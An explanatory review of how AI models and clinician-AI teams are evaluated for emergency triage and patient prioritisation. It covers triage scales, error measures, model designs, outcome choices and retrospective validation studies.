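# How clinician-AI teams are evaluated for patient triage and prioritisation

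## Triage, prioritisation and the role of AI advice

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, usually into a few acuity levels. Nurses triage patients when they arrive at an emergency department, and dispatchers do it over the telephone before an ambulance sets off. Prioritisation is the choice of which waiting patient receives a scarce resource first, such as the next free ambulance, doctor or scan reader. Predictive models now assist with both by estimating, from a patient's record, how likely the patient is to deteriorate or to need urgent treatment. A clinician sees the estimate and decides what to do, and the clinician and the model together form a clinician-AI team. Researchers evaluate whether the team's decisions put the right patients first, and how often they leave a seriously ill patient waiting.

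Triage places a patient on an acuity scale, and the result should depend only on that patient. Prioritisation compares patients who compete for the same resource, so the result for one patient also depends on who else is waiting. A man with chest pain should get the same acuity level on a quiet night as on a crowded evening, but his place in the queue may differ.

In practice, triage and prioritisation overlap. The Emergency Nurses Association, in its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign triage levels according to how many beds are free, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient for the same reason. The association calls this dangerous and wants the level to record the patient's current risk, even when a high-risk patient will have to wait.

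### Three scales

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The nurse works through four decision points in order:

- A: Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
- B: Is the patient at high risk of deterioration, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
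- C: How many different types of resource will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. All blood tests together count as one resource, while blood tests plus a chest X-ray count as two.
- D: Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

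The lower part of this scale therefore measures expected workload more than danger. The ESI also sets no maximum waiting time for any level.

The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, sets a maximum wait for a doctor at each of its five levels: 0, 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes. Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*. The nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts to match the main complaint, such as "Headache" or "Shortness of breath", then goes down a ranked list of signs and assigns the level that matches the first sign the patient has.

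The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), is a sum of points for vital signs. British hospitals use it to assess new arrivals and monitor patients on the wards. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, with more points the further a reading is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points.

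A woman with a chest infection scores 6 on the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), if she is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), has an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air (1), a systolic pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), and is alert (0). A total of 5 or 6 calls for urgent review by a ward doctor or acute team nurse. If she needed oxygen to stay at 95%, her total would be 8, and a total of 7 or more calls for emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. Any single reading extreme enough to score 3 points also prompts an urgent review, whatever the total.

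The college says the score should not be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness, and advises caution in using it after spinal cord injury.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent. An under-triaged patient may get worse while waiting. *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* points out that over-triage can delay the assessment of patients who are truly unwell, particularly when many less urgent patients are waiting. This harm is harder to find in patient records because it falls on someone other than the over-triaged patient.

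*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measured delays in treatment after under-triage among 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions at 21 Californian emergency departments. Among patients with bleeding around the brain who received a drug to lower blood pressure, the order came after about 118 minutes if a nurse had under-triaged them and 85 minutes if not. For a tear in the aorta, the corresponding drug order came after 48 minutes instead of 31. Under-triage made almost no difference for a major heart attack, because nurses in these departments ordered a heart tracing within minutes for anyone with a possible heart attack. So the harm from a wrong triage level depends on what else the department does. The study was observational, and although the researchers adjusted for vital signs and main complaint,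 an illness that is hard to recognise at triage may also be hard to recognise later, so under-triage may not explain the whole delay.

Under-triage is also associated with more deaths in trauma care. *Right patient to the right place* found that 20% of under-triaged trauma patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of correctly triaged patients of similar age and severity. This is why many clinicians accept a good deal of over-triage to reduce under-triage. Over-triage causes the most problems at night and at weekends, when, as *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* notes, a trauma team called out for a lightly injured patient leaves few staff for anyone else.

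The largest count of these errors comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which judged triage decisions in 5.3 million visits by what happened afterwards. It classed 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. A patient at level 3 who later needed a lifesaving treatment counted as under-triaged. A patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. The second rule seems too harsh on caution to me, because a patient with alarming symptoms that one test explained would count as over-triaged, although the nurse may have been right to worry.

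The reference standard is the later measurement or judgement used to decide whether a triage decision was right. Error rates depend on it, so they are comparable only between studies that define errors the same way. Zachariasse and colleagues used a different standard for the Manchester system and found under-triage in 6% to 14% of adults across three hospitals. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, reported under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, with the lowest from a study that counted only under-triage likely to cause harm.

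### Four places where a clinician picks from several patients

Clinicians at an ambulance dispatch desk never see the patients. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* describes how this works in Uppsala, Sweden. A nurse asks a set of questions based on the caller's main complaint, then gives the call one of four priorities, from 1A (cardiac arrest, for example) down to 2B. The nurse may hold 2B calls to keep an ambulance free for more urgent ones. On a busy day, several calls may be on hold when an ambulance becomes free, and somebody has to choose between patients with the same low priority. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI risk scores in this situation.

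Emergency waiting rooms have a similar problem in the middle of the scale. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, staff see patients at the top levels within minutes and often send those at the bottom to a separate fast track, while the 50% to 70% of patients at ESI level 3 face long and uncertain waits. In the Californian data, 61% of patients were at level 3. The scale does not rank patients within a level, so it cannot help a nurse choose among ten patients at level 3.

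How many patients share an urgency level depends on the triage scale and on the staff who apply it. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared triage systems in Dutch hospitals. Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) put 92% of patients with chest pain in the middle level, compared with 53% for nurses using the Manchester system. But all the ESI patients came from one hospital, so local habits may explain part of the difference.

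On a hospital ward, the scarce resource is the team that responds when a patient deteriorates. The Royal College of Physicians wants such teams available at all hours and free of other duties, but one team cannot attend two patients at once, and NEWS2 prescribes the same emergency response for a patient with 7 points as for a patient with 12. Under the college's chart *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), nurses measure a patient with 5 or more points at least hourly, but may leave up to six hours between readings for a patient with 1 to 4 points and twelve hours for a patient with none. A patient may therefore look safest on the list only because nobody has measured them recently.

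A radiologist deciding which unread scan to open first faces a different difficulty, because the evidence of urgency is in the scans themselves. The doctor who ordered a scan may have marked it urgent or routine, but if a routine scan shows an unexpected brain haemorrhage, nobody knows until someone opens the file. Software can examine the images before any radiologist does, and so provide information that no person yet has.

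### What the clinician sees, and who decides

The simplest form of AI advice is a suggested acuity level, which a nurse can compare with their own. Another is a risk score, which estimates how likely the patient is to have a bad outcome or need urgent care. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes one such project, in which Dana Sax's team at Kaiser Permanente is building predictions of critical illness and hospital admission into the electronic health record. Both forms describe one patient at a time and leave the clinician to compare patients.

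Other forms of AI advice compare patients for the clinician. Software can highlight one patient among those waiting, and *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of research on dispatch, covers a model that selects the highest-priority ambulance request. Software can also reorder the whole list, such as a list of unread scans. An alert, by contrast, interrupts a clinician who is busy with something else, usually because a score has crossed a threshold.

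Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* and found that clinicians consider technical charts of a model's reasoning a burden and prefer short, plain-language summaries that follow clinical guidelines. They also found that generative AI tends to over-triage.

In all these arrangements the clinician makes the final decision, as was the case before AI. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* reports that nurses can overrule the Manchester category if they disagree with it. The Royal College of Physicians says a clinician's concern should always override NEWS2 when the clinician thinks a patient needs more care, but it gives no matching instruction to override a high score and provide less care.

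A clinician's formal authority to override the AI can have little practical effect. A nurse who sees a suggested triage level must still enter one, and so has a chance to consider the suggestion. But a radiologist who opens the top scan on a reordered list accepts the software's ranking without making a decision, and would need a reason to look further down the list to override it.

### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

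Most studies of triage report the same few measures of accuracy. The table shows 1,000 imaginary patients in proportions that closely match those in the Californian study by Sax and colleagues. "Critical" means that the patient later needed a critical intervention, such as a breathing tube or an emergency drug.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse chose level 1 or 2 | 20 | 161 | 181 |
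| Nurse chose level 3, 4 or 5 | 10 | 809 | 819 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of critical patients whom the nurse rated as urgent, here 20 of 30, or 67%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom the nurse rated as less urgent, here 809 of 970, or 83%. The positive predictive value, which is the chance that a patient rated as urgent is in fact critical, is 20 in 181, or 11%. It is low because critical patients are rare, and it falls further as they become rarer. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (Gasparini, Gobbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for children's emergency visits that raised sensitivity for critical care needs from 54% to 78%. Only 0.3% of the children had such needs, and about 99 of every 100 warnings were false.

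Sensitivity and specificity depend on a cut-off, here the line between levels 2 and 3. Moving the line down catches more critical patients but also wrongly prioritises more of the others. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over every possible cut-off. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If we knew only which side of the line each patient in the table fell on, the critical patient would rank higher in 55.6% of pairs of one critical and one non-critical patient, lower in 5.5% and equal in 38.9%, giving an AUC of 0.75. Most of these pairs never wait at the same time, so a good AUC does not guarantee a good order in any particular queue.

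Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every patient's predicted risk were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a hospital that calls its response team at a predicted risk of 10% would miss every patient whose correct risk was between 10% and 20%.

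### Why a test of the model is not enough

All these measures can be calculated for a model that no clinician has ever used, so they don't show what happens when a clinician uses it. The medical news site ReachMD reported that risk scores for emergency patients in the MARS-ED trial in Maastricht reached an AUC of 0.84. Doctors saw the score after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan, and they changed the treatment plan for 1 of 644 patients.

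AI advice can also make nurses miss more critical patients than they would alone. Suppose a model catches 24 of the 30 critical patients in the table: 16 of the 20 whom the nurses caught, and 8 of the 10 whom they missed. Alone, it catches 4 more than the nurses. If the nurses raise a patient's level whenever the model gives a warning, and otherwise keep their own rating, the team catches 28. If they ignore the model, the team catches 20. If they dismiss its warnings but are reassured by its low scores, they also miss the 4 patients whom only they had caught, and the team catches 16. The model's sensitivity is 80% in all three cases, so a hospital can only find out which result it will get by testing the nurses and the model together.

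## How a model turns patient data into a ranking

The scores and warnings that a nurse sees usually come from a model that assesses one patient at a time. Ordinary software then sorts the scores into a list. The researchers behind *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* built such a model for ambulance calls in Uppsala, and their work illustrates most of the steps:

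1. Choose what to predict. The Uppsala team chose three outcomes: admission to hospital, critical care (intensive care or death in hospital) and death within two days.
2. Collect what is known when the decision is made. A dispatch nurse knows the patient's age and sex, the time of the call, the distance to the nearest emergency department, the main complaint and the caller's answers to a set of questions.
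3. Train the model on past patients, adjusting it until its predictions fit what happened to them. The team used 24,608 patients from 2016 and 2017.
4. Score new patients. For each of 13,595 patients from 2018, the team made one prediction per outcome, put the three on a common scale and averaged them.
5. Sort the waiting patients by score.
6. Display the result to the clinician.

The study ended at the fourth step, where the team compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. A weakness of the third step is that the team had to leave out 44% of its records, partly because some patients never went to hospital and so had no hospital outcome. A dispatcher using the model would still get scores for callers like these, even though the model was not trained on any.

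A display can also show change over time. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*, Roberts, Pelkonen and colleagues (2026) show doctors a number and a graph of how it has changed. With the graph, a doctor can tell a patient who is getting worse from one who has been equally ill for days.

### What each type of data adds

The emergency call is the first source of patient data, but dispatch models rarely use the audio because call handlers have already reduced it to notes or preset answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review, lists a French study that used recordings of triage conversations, but as transcripts, which omit the speaker's tone and any laboured breathing.

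Records made up of preset answers have many gaps. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023) used 361,506 calls from Singapore, where handlers have about a minute to decide. The patient's age was missing in 13% of calls, and in 26% the handler had not asked about breathing. The researchers therefore made "not asked" a possible answer to every question. This answer is itself informative, since handlers had not asked about bleeding in 85% of the calls that turned out to be critical, compared with 62% of those that turned out not to be emergencies.

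Free text can include details that a form has no field for. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, took dispatchers' notes from Nanning, China, and recorded which of the 300 most common pairs of Chinese characters each note contained. A model using only this text reached an AUC of 0.803. Adding age, sex and the time of the call raised the AUC only to 0.808.

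Ambulance crews and triage nurses can measure vital signs once they reach the patient. In Uppsala, at least one vital sign was missing for a quarter of patients, and for a third of those with the highest priority, perhaps because crews were busy treating them. *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout* (2026) points out that normal ranges for vital signs change as children grow, so a nurse's description may be more informative than the numbers.

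Models can also use the notes that triage nurses write. Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz (2026), in *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission*, studied patients at triage levels 3 to 5 in Poznań, Poland. The notes greatly improved predictions of admission but barely improved predictions of intensive care or death. The model had little vital-sign data to use besides the notes, since nurses had recorded a pulse for fewer than half of the patients in the test period and a breathing rate for only 6%. The researchers' method counts words and does not interpret negation, so a note ruling out chest pain still counts as mentioning it. The median note also shrank from 124 characters in November 2025 to 55 in December, and a model trained on long notes may do worse on short ones.

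Past records are available as soon as staff identify the patient. Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2018), in *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning*, found that adding a patient's history significantly improved predictions of admission. But a hospital may know little about a patient who is new or usually treated elsewhere. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes patient histories from a Boston hospital, coded as sequences of short symbols. Half of the 228,508 patients used for training had histories of 337 symbols or fewer, while the longest history had 221,352.

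Laboratory results arrive later, and only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. A missing result therefore often means that nobody thought the test was necessary.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) tested its value in emergency patients who had one within 90 minutes of arrival. The researchers tried adding either a few standard ECG measurements, such as the time between heartbeats, or the whole waveform. The waveform gave the larger gain, but the researchers also switched from decision trees to a neural network when they added it, so the ECG may not account for all of the improvement. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner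 comparison in intensive care, using the same kind of network for the routine data with and without the ECG. The average gain was much smaller. Intensive care patients already have hundreds of other measurements, which may also explain part of the difference.

Images are available only after a patient has had a scan, so they can help to rank unread scans but not patients in a waiting room. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) noted that the leading radiology models of the time used only the pixels, whereas doctors interpret a scan more accurately when they know the patient's history and blood results.

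| Data added | Patients | Outcome predicted | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch notes (Li and colleagues) | Callers with heart or breathing symptoms | Critical outcome before hospital | 0.681 | 0.808 |
| Ambulance data, including vital signs (Uppsala) | Ambulance patients | Three outcomes, range | 0.70–0.79 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Triage notes (Konieczka and colleagues) | Emergency, levels 3 to 5 | Admission | 0.763 | 0.835 |
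| Triage notes (Konieczka and colleagues) | Emergency, levels 3 to 5 | Intensive care or death within 7 days | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| ECG measurements (Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues) | Emergency | 15 kinds of deterioration, average | 0.837 | 0.866 |
| ECG waveform (Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues) | Emergency | 15 kinds of deterioration, average | 0.837 | 0.912 |
| ECG waveform (López Alcaraz and colleagues, 2026) | Intensive care | 33 outcomes, average | 0.858 | 0.865 |

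Each gain depends on what the model already had. Dispatch notes look very valuable partly because a dispatcher has so little else.

### Handling gaps and combining data types

Most models need a value in every field. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues filled each gap with the median value from the training patients and added a yes/no column to show which values were filled in. Without that column, the model would process a missing reading as if it were a typical one.

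Researchers also have to combine different types of data, such as a pulse rate and a paragraph of text, a process they call fusion. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of breast imaging, names three approaches: early, joint (also called intermediate) and late.

Early fusion puts all the data into one table and trains one model on it. Konieczka and colleagues did this with their notes and structured data, which gave their model 9,104 inputs, nearly all of them words or pairs of words.

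In intermediate fusion, a separate neural network converts each type of data into a list of numbers. The model then joins the lists and uses further layers to make the prediction. All the parts train together, so each network learns to extract features that are useful in combination with the other data. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues combined ECG waveforms with routine data this way. Terminology varies between papers, and a similar design is called late fusion in the 2026 intensive care study.

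Late fusion trains a complete model for each type of data and combines only their predictions. In *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout*, decision trees process a child's vital signs, a language model processes the nurse's note, and a simple formula merges the two results into a triage level. Separate models make it easy to replace one part, but the formula cannot use details from different types of data that matter only in combination. For example, a pulse of 80 is reassuring in most adults with an infection, but less so if the note mentions a drug that slows the heart.

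Any fused model may come to rely on one type of data and make little use of the rest. The children's triage study uses modality dropout, which is meant to prevent this by hiding one type of data at random during training so that the model has to learn from the other.

The fusion method may matter less than the data. *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that an earlier triage model, DeepTriager, scored an AUC of 0.959 with an elaborate fusion method and 0.956 when its developers simply joined the lists.

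### A data-rich hospital and a field setting

After a train crash or an earthquake, triage staff have no blood results and often no records. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure how much a model's performance drops under those conditions. Its hospital setting includes vital signs, the main complaint, bedside observations and early blood tests. Its field setting leaves out the blood tests but keeps vital signs, simple observations and notes, such as whether the patient is alert. In both settings, the model predicts whether a patient will enter intensive care within 24 hours or die in hospital.

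The best model reached an AUC of 0.73 with the hospital data and 0.79 with the field data. The researchers used a demonstration sample of 64 patients with 222 visits and kept about 30% of it, or roughly 19 patients, for testing. Another analysis in the same paper gave 0.82 for vital signs, observations and blood tests together. The results vary too much to rank the two settings or to conclude that blood tests make triage worse.

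The field setting also includes more information than its name suggests. The models did not use narrative notes, but they did use the triage level that a hospital nurse had assigned, which was among the most influential inputs. At a disaster site, nobody would have assigned that level yet. The benchmark's design is useful, but answering its question requires a run on the full database without the nurse's level.

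### Tree ensembles

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the patient, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24, that ends in a predicted risk. A single tree is crude, so researchers combine hundreds. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting, which the Uppsala team used, builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. According to the review *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, boosted trees do well in triage because they tolerate extreme values and missing data, and can learn that a reading matters only in certain patients.

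Much of the later work on triage models builds on *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* by Levin, Toerper and colleagues (2018), who applied a random forest to vital signs, main complaints and active medical histories from 172,726 emergency visits. The model predicted the risk of three outcomes separately (critical care, an emergency procedure and admission) and converted these risks into a triage level.

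The model's main contribution was to divide the crowded middle level of the Emergency Severity Index, level 3. It moved 14,326 patients from level 3 to a more urgent level. Of those, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% for level 3, and 45.4% were admitted, compared with 18.9%. Several of the researchers had a commercial interest in the tool. Hospitals have since used a version called TriageGO in live care.

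### Transformers trained on health records

*Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes ETHOS, a transformer trained on hospital records instead of ordinary text. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models. The researchers converted each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, or short symbols. A blood test becomes one token for the type of test and another for which tenth of all results the value falls in. Further tokens mark the time between events. The model learns to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word.

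ETHOS estimates a patient's risk by continuing the sequence many times, generating a possible future each time. If 12 of 100 futures include intensive care, the estimated risk is 12%. A hospital can add a new outcome without retraining the model, by counting how many futures contain it. The researchers' display system, ARES, turns these estimates into five colour-coded levels.

This method is imprecise for rare outcomes unless it generates many futures. The researchers used at least 100 for each task. Suppose one patient has a 1% risk of death and another has a 2% risk. With 100 futures each, there is about a 39% chance that the lower-risk patient will die in at least as many futures as the other, and so tie or rank higher.

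For predicting death or intensive care within 12 hours of triage, ETHOS had an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.884 for gradient boosting, 0.807 for the nurses' triage level and 0.638 for the National Early Warning Score. The last comparison is unfair to the score because, as *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* warns, the emergency data lack the measure of consciousness that the score requires.

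The comparison with trees also depends on the data the trees receive. When Renc and colleagues gave boosted trees summaries of the patient's longer history, the AUCs for intensive care were 0.927 for ETHOS and 0.918 for the trees. The gap was wider for death in hospital (0.936 and 0.887). All the data came from one Boston hospital, and the researchers expect that other hospitals would need to retrain the model.

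### Large language models

A hospital can give a general language model a triage note and ask for a triage level, without training the model on the hospital's outcomes. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on 236 cases from a Hong Kong hospital. With instructions alone, the model agreed with a panel of senior nurses in 54% of cases. The researchers then built a system that gives the model relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and similar cases from a store of 3,000 past visits. Agreement rose to 80%, mostly because over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. The system takes about a minute per patient, and it still assigns only one of five levels, so many patients tie.

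The alternative is to ask the model which of two patients should go first, repeat this for many pairs, and build a list from the answers. Here the model does compare patients, but its answers may not fit together. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count circular triads, in which the model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. They measure consistency with

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

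where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible for that many patients. A value of 1 means that no triads are circular.

A model comparing five patients in pairs might put Ann ahead of everyone and Eve behind everyone, but place Bob before Cat, Cat before Dan and Dan before Bob. Those last three comparisons form one circular triad. The maximum for five patients is 5, so the coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Ann is clearly first, but the order of Bob, Cat and Dan depends on how the software resolves this cycle.

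Pokharel and colleagues also ran the whole procedure twice on different samples of pairs and compared the two lists. Of the three models, Llama had the fewest circular triads for emergency patients but the least stable list, while Qwen had the most circular triads and the most stable list. A hospital therefore needs to check both circular triads and stability, though neither check can detect a model that is consistently wrong. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best now available, so the checks are more useful than the scores.

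Comparing pairs also takes much more work as the number of patients grows. Ten waiting patients make 45 pairs, but 500 make 124,750, so the researchers sampled 40% of the pairs for their largest test.

### Choosing the outcome is a value judgement

Tree-based models and transformers both rank patients by whichever outcome their developers choose to predict. In Uppsala, the admission rate barely varied with the dispatcher's priority, from 52% at the highest to 49% at the lowest, while the critical care rate fell from 15.7% to 4.4%. A model that predicts only admission would therefore rank patients very differently from one that predicts critical care.

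Admission also depends on bed availability and local practice. Death is less ambiguous, but some patients will die soon however quickly a doctor sees them. Roberts and colleagues distinguish severity, which is how ill a patient is now, from urgency, which also depends on whether early treatment would help. The need for a rapid intervention comes closest to urgency, although hospital records show only the treatments that patients received, including some they did not need.

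Consider three imaginary patients. Ada, 84, has a broken hip. Ben, 30, is having a severe allergic reaction. Carl, 79, has advanced cancer and pneumonia. A model gives these risks:

| | Admission | Intensive care | Death within two days | Treatment needed within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Ben | 30% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| Carl | 80% | 5% | 25% | 10% |

Ranked by admission alone, Ada goes first. Ranked by death, Carl does. Ranked by intensive care or urgent treatment, Ben does.

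Combining the four outcomes with equal weights of 25% each gives Carl a score of 30.0, Ada 25.5 and Ben 24.0, so Ben goes last. If the hospital instead gives 10% of the weight to admission, 20% each to intensive care and death, and 50% to urgent treatment, Ben scores 32.7, Carl 19.0 and Ada 11.8, so Ben moves from last to first even though none of the predictions has changed.

The Uppsala team gave its three outcomes equal weight because nobody knows their relative importance. It also argued that averaging dilutes the bias in any one outcome, such as bias from a hospital's admission habits. This is reasonable when the biases differ, but averaging cannot remove a bias that all the outcomes share. Equal weighting is also still a choice about importance, because it counts an admission as much as a death.

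Developers make a second value judgement when they decide how bad each kind of error is. Wang and colleagues gave critical calls extra weight in training, and adjusted that weight until the model's under-triage rate was close to that of Singapore's call handlers. On new calls, the model's over-triage rate was 31.1%, compared with 45.7% for the handlers, but its under-triage rate was 8.1%, higher than the handlers' 6.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary urgent responses a service would accept to avoid one dangerous delay.

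### When the model learns from clinicians' judgement

Health records describe what clinicians did as well as how ill the patient was. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a lactate test, so the order predicts a bad outcome even before the result arrives. Renc and colleagues show this in one patient's record, where the lactate order alone raised the estimated combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay from 0.41 to 0.56. The result was higher than at least 80% of other results, yet the estimate then fell back to about its earlier level.

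In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge diagnosis. The lactate order existed at that time, so a check for leakage would not flag it. But the model's warning comes after the doctor has become suspicious, so the doctor learns little from it.

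The effect can be large. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no vital signs, blood results or notes. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record. Yang and colleagues also cite a test of an early sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Its AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the testers removed predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In a similar test, the AUC of an updated version fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so each model needs its own test.

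Models used at the triage desk have fewer test orders to learn from, but their other inputs can still reflect judgements already made about the patient. The Uppsala model's inputs included the priority recommended by the existing dispatch rules, and Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues included the triage level. In Poznań, the words "ophthalmology" and "arranged" in a triage note raised the predicted chance of admission, possibly because another doctor had already referred the patient. Removing such inputs only partly helps, because nurses measure vital signs more often when they are worried about a patient, so the frequency of measurement also reflects their judgement.

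A score that reflects clinicians' decisions can still be useful. A doctor choosing among ten patients may not know that a colleague has just ordered an urgent test for one of them, and a score that reflects the order can alert the doctor to the colleague's concern. But it cannot help a patient whose condition everyone has underestimated. That patient has no urgent tests and few repeat measurements, and a model that has learned to associate this pattern with low risk will rank the patient near the bottom.

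## Tests on past records: does the model put the right patient first?

The easiest way to check a model's ranking is retrospective validation, which means running the model on patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. The researchers freeze the model so that it cannot change in response to the results, give it each record as it stood at triage, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. This puts no patient at risk and takes up no nurse's time. Most of the evidence on AI triage comes from such tests.

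### Choosing the test patients

The test patients must be new to the model, because a model can fit the quirks of the cases it learned from. The simplest method is to set aside a random share of the records, but these come from the same months, staff and forms as the training data. Splitting the records by time is more realistic, because a model in use is always used on patients from a later period. For *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, the Uppsala team extracted its 2018 test records only after settling its methods using earlier calls. The model did about as well on the 2018 calls as it had in tests within the earlier data. Its dispatch scores had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for the priorities that nurses had given the same calls.

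A model can also become less accurate over time. Spangler and colleagues, who later tested a successor to this model in live dispatch, regularly checked how well its scores matched the patients' early warning scores. They retrained it in December 2021 after signs that it might be getting worse, and again in June 2024 when a second region joined. A retrospective result therefore applies to one version of a model in one period.

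External validation is a harder test, in which the frozen model scores patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Nurses there may word their notes differently, and doctors may admit patients more or less readily.

Test records also lose some of their value once researchers have seen the results, because they may then adjust the model to fit those records. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, set aside 30% of their 1,842 patients at a Chinese hospital but had already examined that group in their original analysis. They therefore did not call it an independent test and relied instead on cross-validation within the other 70%, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The best two of their five methods had an average AUC of 0.83, only slightly above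 the 0.82 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

### Keeping later information out

A fair test also has to recreate what staff knew at the time. Wu and colleagues set the prediction time at the completion of the triage record and used only data recorded by then. They counted critical events in the next 72 hours and excluded anyone who had already had one.

Later information can still enter a test through the choice of patients. Wu and colleagues studied only patients who went on to observation or hospital care. This group included 2,518 of the 61,384 adults triaged, before further exclusions. A nurse cannot know at triage who will be in it. The test therefore leaves out 96% of the people a nurse would have to rank, and the model might perform better or worse on them.

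A completed record also doesn't show the order in which information arrived. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped 475 nurse–patient conversations at five points and asked six language models for a triage level each time. Another language model generated 425 of the conversations, and clinicians wrote the other 50. The models picked out relevant details from the later turns, but the probability they gave to the correct level fell as the conversation went on, which a test using only finished records would not show.

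### What the pooled studies found

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found only four similar enough to combine. All four predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. They date from 2018 to 2021, and none tested a large language model.

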